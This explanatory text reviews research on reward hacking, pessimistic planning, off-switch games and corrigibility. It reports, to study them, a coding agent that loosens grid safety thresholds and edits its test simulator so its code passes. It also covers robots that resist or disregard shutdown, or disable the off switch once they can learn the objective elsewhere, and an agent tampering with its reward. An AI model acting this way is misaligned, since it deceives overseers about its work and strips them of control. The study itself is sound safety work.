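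For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the penalty on leaving the reference model, though they say the two need not match. With this choice, caution would make the trained model give the padded response much less often. If the response's advantage were normally distributed with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 2, its effective advantage would be 3 at β = 1 and 1 at β = 0.5. The model would then give the response 2% of the time instead of 13% at β = 1, and 0.7% instead of 96% at β = 0.5.

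They also derive a second formula by treating training as Bayesian inference about which responses are optimal. This formula changes both minus signs to plus signs, so it raises the reward of an uncertain response. The response whose reward could be 1 or −1 would get +0.43 at β = 1. As in Lavaland, a distribution over rewards makes an agent cautious only if the planner uses it pessimistically.

The paper's main text reports no experiments, and its formula depends on a good p. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. An error shared by all members is more serious. If every member gives the padded response an advantage of exactly 5, the effective advantage is 5 at every β, and the trained model still gives that response 13% or 96% of the time.

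### Choosing among 512 answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism in best-of-N sampling, without further training of the language model. In this method, the language model generates N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N produces more good responses, but also more that the reward model scores too highly.

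Their penalty measures how unusual a response is. They took the internal features that the reward model computes from a response and trained a second, smaller network to predict them. This network learned only from ordinary responses to questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It predicts the features of familiar responses well and those of strange ones badly, so its squared error can serve as the penalty:

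cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a response counted as good only if its final answer was correct. For each rule, the table gives the percentage correct at the best N and at N = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
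|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about three points. A developer could also avoid much of the decline by stopping at the best N, but would need correct answers to find it.

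On the other two sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most predictable response. The margins of error overlap at the peak on MATH-500, but the difference on BigBench-Hard is large. The score was evidently worse than useless there, since selecting by it gave a correct answer only 1.7% of the time at N = 512. The experiment supports staying close to familiar behaviour, much as an offline agent stays close to its log. It gives less support to the idea that a planner can combine an uncertain reward with a measure of uncertainty and do better than with either alone.

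A badly chosen measure of uncertainty also hurt performance. When Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a penalty based on the features of a random network, peak accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.0% as they increased the penalty's weight. At N = 512, this penalty recovered at most 3.7 points, compared with 9.8 for the penalty based on the reward model's own features.

They prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified case with linear rewards, under assumptions they call somewhat strong. The proof does not cover errors the reward model makes on ordinary responses. For example, if the reward model overrates caveats and most responses contain caveats, the second network will predict them easily and the penalty will be small.

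### Outliers during training

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea while the language model is still training. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers and is trained to keep only the information that predicts human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that reward-hacked responses lay far from those the same model gave before reinforcement learning. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers.

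Their method subtracts a penalty for that distance from the reward. They prove that this amounts to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed space, and they report that GPT-4 judged the resulting responses better than those produced with a standard reward model. They also monitor the distance during training. If ordinary responses follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, only 1% of them lie more than 3.03 from the centre. A rising share beyond that point suggests reward hacking, and developers can stop training early.

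According to Miao and colleagues, the usual penalty for leaving the reference model can hold back a good response that merely uses unfamiliar words, because it acts on the probability of every token. Their penalty lets the wording change as long as the compressed description of the response stays ordinary. But that description is only as good as the human comparisons behind it. Their analysis also used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses, so it could miss an error that GPT-4 shares with the reward model.

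### Tools and long tasks

The dynamics are no longer certain once a language model can use tools. After it runs a program, the next part of the text is the program's output, which the model didn't write and may not predict. Web pages, colleagues' replies and the state of a database are uncertain in the same way. If an agent predicts the result of each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly.

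Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent doesn't know its environment at first, and its outcomes include future requests, incoming data and test logs. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

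Looser thresholds raise two questions: whether they will cause a blackout, which concerns dynamics, and whether the company would accept that risk for fewer shutdowns, which concerns rewards. A penalty on unusual responses may not address either, because each edit can look like routine maintenance. The agent would need some doubt about both how the grid behaves and whether fewer shutdowns are what the company wants.

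Experience reduces only the first of these doubts, and reducing it can make the second more dangerous. Marklund and colleagues observe that an agent acting at random would be very unlikely to get a code change accepted, and even less likely to black out a region. They interpret early stopping and penalties for diverging from a reference model as ways to limit how much an agent learns about its environment. An agent that has learned how the simulator scores its code can predict its test results more reliably, but it has also learned what to change in the simulator to pass.

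## Whether pessimism leads an agent to defer or only to avoid

The coding agent could settle its doubt about the safety thresholds by asking the company whether fewer shutdowns are worth a higher risk of blackouts. It could also leave the thresholds alone and ask nobody. A worst-case planner has no obvious reason to ask, since leaving the thresholds alone is already safe.

A rival view holds that an agent defers because a person knows something it doesn't, and using that knowledge will improve its results on average. On this view, deference doesn't depend on pessimism.

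### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this view its standard mathematical form. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U but has a probability distribution over it. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

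Suppose the person is rational, in the sense that she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, and

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 ).

The left side is the average value of waiting, and the right side is the best average the robot can get by deciding alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The difference between the two sides is

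Δ = min{ E[ max(U, 0) ], E[ max(−U, 0) ] }.

At the sown bed, let U be the return of the short cut minus the return of the road, and suppose the robot takes the road if it is refused permission to cross. U is 3 with probability 0.9 and −12 with probability 0.1. Crossing without asking is worth 1.5 on average and waiting is worth 2.7, so Δ is 1.2.

The robot in this proof maximises expected reward and isn't pessimistic. But it can't plan as if the mean reward were the true one because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the off switch lets it learn more about the reward. A person's decision to press the switch is evidence about what she wants.

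A robot still has an incentive to ask first when it is confident, but the incentive is smaller. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5.

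### What the proof assumes about people

The robot gains from waiting only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which can't be better than the larger of the two. A robot that is certain of U also has no reason to wait for anyone who might make the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

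They model an ordinary fallible person as one who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β here means the person makes more mistakes, whereas in inverse reward design it means fewer. At the sown bed with β = 2, the person allows a harmless crossing 82% of the time and almost never allows a harmful one, and the robot gains 0.70 by waiting. With β = 7, she allows a harmless crossing 61% of the time and a harmful one 15% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.05 less than crossing, so the robot crosses without asking.

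For a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and with the person's good sense. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random.

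Designers could therefore strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average value of the game was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

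### What the robot would pay for an answer

In the basic off-switch game, the agent incurs no penalty for waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the game's main results hold only when feedback carries no penalty. In practice, questions take up people's time, and the penalty an agent will accept for asking shows how much it values the answer.

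Suppose the robot can give up c units of reward to ask its designers what the ground is worth, and they always answer correctly. If the ground is worth 0, the robot crosses it and gets 9. If the ground is worth −15, the robot takes the road and gets 6. Asking returns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 − c = 8.7 − c on average. Crossing without asking returns 7.5 on average, so a robot that maximizes average reward asks when c is below 1.2.

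A worst-case planner never asks a question if asking reduces its return by c > 0. Under the worst answer, it takes the road and gets 6 − c, but it could take the road without asking and get 6. If c = 0, it is indifferent between asking and not asking.

Between these extremes, let the robot use BROIL's blend, with weight λ on the average and 1 − λ on the CVaR over the worst tenth of the reward posterior. That tenth contains only the harmful case, so the three options score

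- asking: λ(8.7 − c) + (1 − λ)(6 − c) = 6 + 2.7λ − c
- the road: 6
- crossing without asking: 7.5λ − 6(1 − λ) = 13.5λ − 6.

The highest price the robot will pay is the smaller of 2.7λ and 12 − 10.8λ.

| Weight on the average, λ | Choice without asking | Highest price for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Road | 0 |
| 0.5 | Road | 1.35 |
| 8/9 | Indifferent | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | Short cut | 1.74 |
| 1 | Short cut | 1.2 |

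These values come from a toy case and have no meaning outside it. They rise and then fall as pessimism increases because an answer is worth most to a robot that can hardly decide between its options. A little pessimism makes the crossing less attractive than it is to the averaging robot, and finding out whether it is safe becomes worth up to twice as much. With more pessimism, the robot clearly prefers the road and has little use for the answer.

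If its advisers are unreliable, a pessimist may decline to ask them even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose the designers' answer is wrong 5% of the time, whatever the truth. After hearing that the ground is worth 0, the robot gives the harmful case a weight of only 0.6%. The CVaR of crossing is then about 8.1, so it would cross even at λ = 0. Before asking, however, it can foresee that if the bed does matter, there is a 5% chance that it will get the wrong answer and drive over it. The CVaR of asking and then acting on the answer is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−6) = 5.4, so the robot prefers to take the road without asking and get 6. An averaging robot would still give up as much as about 1.0 in reward for the answer.

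Drawing on the philosopher Lara Buchak, Neth argues that agents that pay special attention to bad outcomes also give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence, so they can be required to avoid free information. The same can happen to agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Neth adds that I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information assumes that an agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Since exact updating is computationally intractable in general, he doubts that any real agent should be certain of that.

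All this depends on the road being available. Suppose the robot has only two short cuts, and exactly one of them crosses a sown bed. The clear route returns 9 and the other −6, and the robot is 90% sure which is which. The averaging robot expects 7.5 from guessing and 9 − c from asking, where c is the return lost by asking, so it will accept a c of up to 1.5. A worst-case planner assumes −6 on either route and will accept up to 15. If it can toss a coin between the routes, its worst-case average is 1.5 and it will accept up to 7.5. Pessimism can thus be a strong reason to ask when the agent has no option that is acceptable under every reward function, but an agent with such an option can take it without asking the person.

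### Why a pessimist hands over to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent hands over to its mentor because it judges its own plan, but not the mentor's, by the worst model it keeps. The agent has already picked the policy with the highest worst-case value, so if it judged the mentor's policy the same way, that policy could never score higher than the agent's own. It would then hand over only when every plan had a worst-case value of zero.

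The designers have in effect told the agent to trust the mentor more than it trusts itself. This may be wise, but it is separate from planning for the worst, and an agent given only pessimism will avoid risky actions without deferring to the mentor.

### Choosing what to ask

Inverse reward design did not change its robot's posterior about beds, and its inventors expected the robot to need follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) works out which questions the robot should ask.

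"Active Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a flight-shopping assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the right flight from a training list, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer from her reward function only that the $7 flight was the best on the list. The active version then offers her two deliberately inferior reward functions, one that would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns something about overnight flights that no question about the best flight would have revealed.

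The robot chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H[answer] − average over r of H[answer | r].

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits, and r ranges over the reward functions the robot considers possible. The first term favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. The second discounts questions that are unpredictable only because the designer would be guessing.

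Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on the flight task, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the robot should approach or avoid. In most tests the robot began with a million possible reward functions, asked 20 questions, and then acted in 100 new environments. In a comparison that used only 10,000 possible reward functions, even randomly chosen small questions led to better results than plain inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better than choosing at random. A method that needs little computation, building each question one option at a time, did as well as a search through 10,000 random questions.

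In another experiment, the designer's true reward depended on products of features, but the designer still answered questions only about simple linear rewards. The robot could learn the true reward from these answers if its hypotheses included such products. If it wrongly assumed a linear reward, it became confident and performed badly.

The designers in these tests were simulated, and they made errors at exactly the rate the robot assumed, which real people won't do. The robot also plans with the posterior mean, so pessimism did not produce the gains. The gains support the rival view that an agent can benefit from asking without being pessimistic.

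However, information gain differs from the value of an answer. At the sown bed, a reliable answer provides 0.47 bits whether the possible penalty is 15 or 0.15. With a penalty of 0.15, the short cut would return at least 8.85, so the robot would cross regardless of the answer. A robot that asks the most informative question may therefore use up its designers' patience on questions whose answers would not change what it does.

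Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap in the method. If a feature never appears in the training environment, as with lava in Lavaland, no question posed in that environment can reveal its weight. They suggest designing environments that contain the missing features, but someone must first think to include a flower bed, for example. Until then, only cautious planning would keep the robot off flower beds.

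### Asking before an irreversible action

Uncertainty about the dynamics can also be a reason for an agent to ask a person for help, especially where a mistake is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell from what it has seen which is which. It can't safely try an unknown action, but if it ignores one, it may miss the high reward.

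An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Its payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. A risk of 1% per round leaves a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, so the agent's mistakes must shrink towards zero in total, not just on average.

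The agent never observes its payoffs. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. It can carry that lesson over to similar situations because of an assumption called local generalisation:

| μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Here μ is the payoff and L is a constant. If L = 0.5 and the robot has asked the mentor about ground at distance 0.02 from the ground ahead, repeating the mentor's action raises the risk by at most 0.01. The distance is between descriptions of the two situations, so it can reflect soil and slope as well as position.

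They show that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They also show that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn in settings where no catastrophe is possible, the agent's total shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking can both go to zero.

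The 2025 paper extends this to agents that pursue reward in a world with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path. An agent that falls into Hell therefore doesn't succeed just by doing as well as possible there, as it would under some definitions of success. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall per step and how often it asks for help both go to zero, though perhaps slowly. Their bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound per step falls to 3% of its initial size after a million steps when n = 1, but only to 53% when n = 10.

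These agents ask when a situation is unlike any they have asked about before, rather than taking a worst case over models. MOReL also detects unfamiliar situations but only avoids them, partly because it trains from a fixed log and has nobody to ask.

### Who holds the missing knowledge

When a robot is uncertain about slipping, a friction sensor may be as good a source of information as a person. In the dynamics version of the short cut, an averaging robot that learned which model was true would have an expected reward of 0.9 × 8.42 + 0.1 × 6, or about 8.18, compared with 7.61 if it crossed without knowing. It would therefore give up as much as 0.57 in reward for the information, whether it came from a person or a sensor.

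Evidence about the value of the bed has to come from people, though it could be an old letter or a fence rather than an answer to a question. The agent's calculation therefore depends more reliably on people, but they don't necessarily keep control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the off switch is the only source of information about the objective in their game. If there were other sources, a robot might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

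The mentor in the proofs by Plaut and colleagues can supply knowledge of either the dynamics or the rewards. Since the agent copies actions and never sees payoffs, the 2024 guarantee holds whether an action is dangerous because the ground gives way or because the designers would hate the result. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that copies a mentor's careless crossings of the bed has no shortfall.

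Garber and colleagues show that an agent can have reason to defer even when it knows exactly what the person wants. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion program is made for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program scores 0.

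| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without mentioning which program it has, the user should agree only on version 2.0, and the average score is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and requests permission only for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant in this example therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user because it has information she lacks. If they could share all their information, they would run the program only when it matched the computer, and the average would be 2.

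An assistant can always defer safely to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, the results are less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct examples in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the best assistant defer less often. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can have the same effect.

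This weakens the rival view as a basis for safety. If an agent defers because a person knows more, it has less reason to defer as it learns more itself.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* takes this worry further. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. According to the argument, an agent uncertain about its objective may let people correct it, but it has an even better option, which is to learn the objective by observing people and then pursue it without them.

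Suppose the designers have one of three aims, all equally likely. The robot can score 10 on whichever aim it pursues, but nothing on the other two. People working without it would score 6 on the right one. If the robot guesses, its expected score is 3.3, so if it had to choose now, it would stand aside and let people score 6. But if it can watch people until it knows their aim, it can expect to score 10. It then has a reason to resist being switched off today, because that would prevent it from learning the aim and acting on it.

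If designers keep a robot uncertain by giving it doubts that no observation can resolve, then nothing people do is evidence about the aim, and the robot has no reason to listen to them. An averaging robot will instead act on the mean of its remaining hypotheses.

One reply is that a robot can harmlessly stop deferring if it has learned the right objective, because it would be doing what people want. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be of little use. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the robot will learn the right objective.

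Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that designers shouldn't rely on that. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them.) Carey constructs cases in which programmers make an error in the set of reward functions that the robot considers, and the error removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. This can happen to the robot that misread the careless drivers and became certain that the short cut was worth 0.69 more than the road. If its designers now tell it to stop, and it believes that people occasionally give such orders by mistake, it will conclude that this order is a mistake.

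Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is not quite sure of the colour, so it has something to learn from people, but it has no doubt about the paperclips. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a related result about a robot that takes orders. If the robot's model of a person's preferences omits something she cares about, it will keep taking worse actions than it could, with positive probability, indefinitely.

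*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such agents treat a shutdown order as evidence about rewards. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is a feature, because a robot that weighs orders against everything else it knows can disregard a misspoken one, which is part of what makes it useful. Carey argued that it is a bug. The two positions are partly compatible, because Milli and colleagues' argument concerns a robot with a sound model of people, while Carey's concerns a robot without one, which is the case the off switch is mainly meant for.

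Pessimism can keep a robot avoiding harm after it has stopped asking. A robot that has learned all it can and stopped asking may still give the harmful score for the bed a weight of 0.1. An averaging robot will then cross the bed, while a worst-case planner will keep to the road for as long as the harmful case stays in its set.

### Deference as a separate rule

Carey proposes looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions than a fully correct prior over reward functions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. Nayebi takes a similar approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, giving the agent five separate utility functions for deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The agent considers the task only after satisfying the other four, so no amount of task reward can make up for ignoring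 an order. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also contains a proof that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single stream of rewards can meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction in every environment that offers the following two options. The agent can shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or it can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the highest ordinary reward.

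An agent whose designers ranked deference above the task defers even if it isn't pessimistic and doesn't think the person is better informed. The designers still have to define what counts as an order or a switch, and who is entitled to use the switch. That is less to define than everything they value, but they can still get it wrong.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still do so together. Suppose two robots from rival farms want the same harvest slot, and the one that waits for permission may lose it. If each expects the other to go ahead without asking, waiting lowers its expected reward, even though asking carries no penalty of its own. At the sown bed, an answer was worth 1.2 to the averaging robot, so a 20% chance of losing a slot worth 7, an expected loss of 1.4, would be enough to stop it asking.
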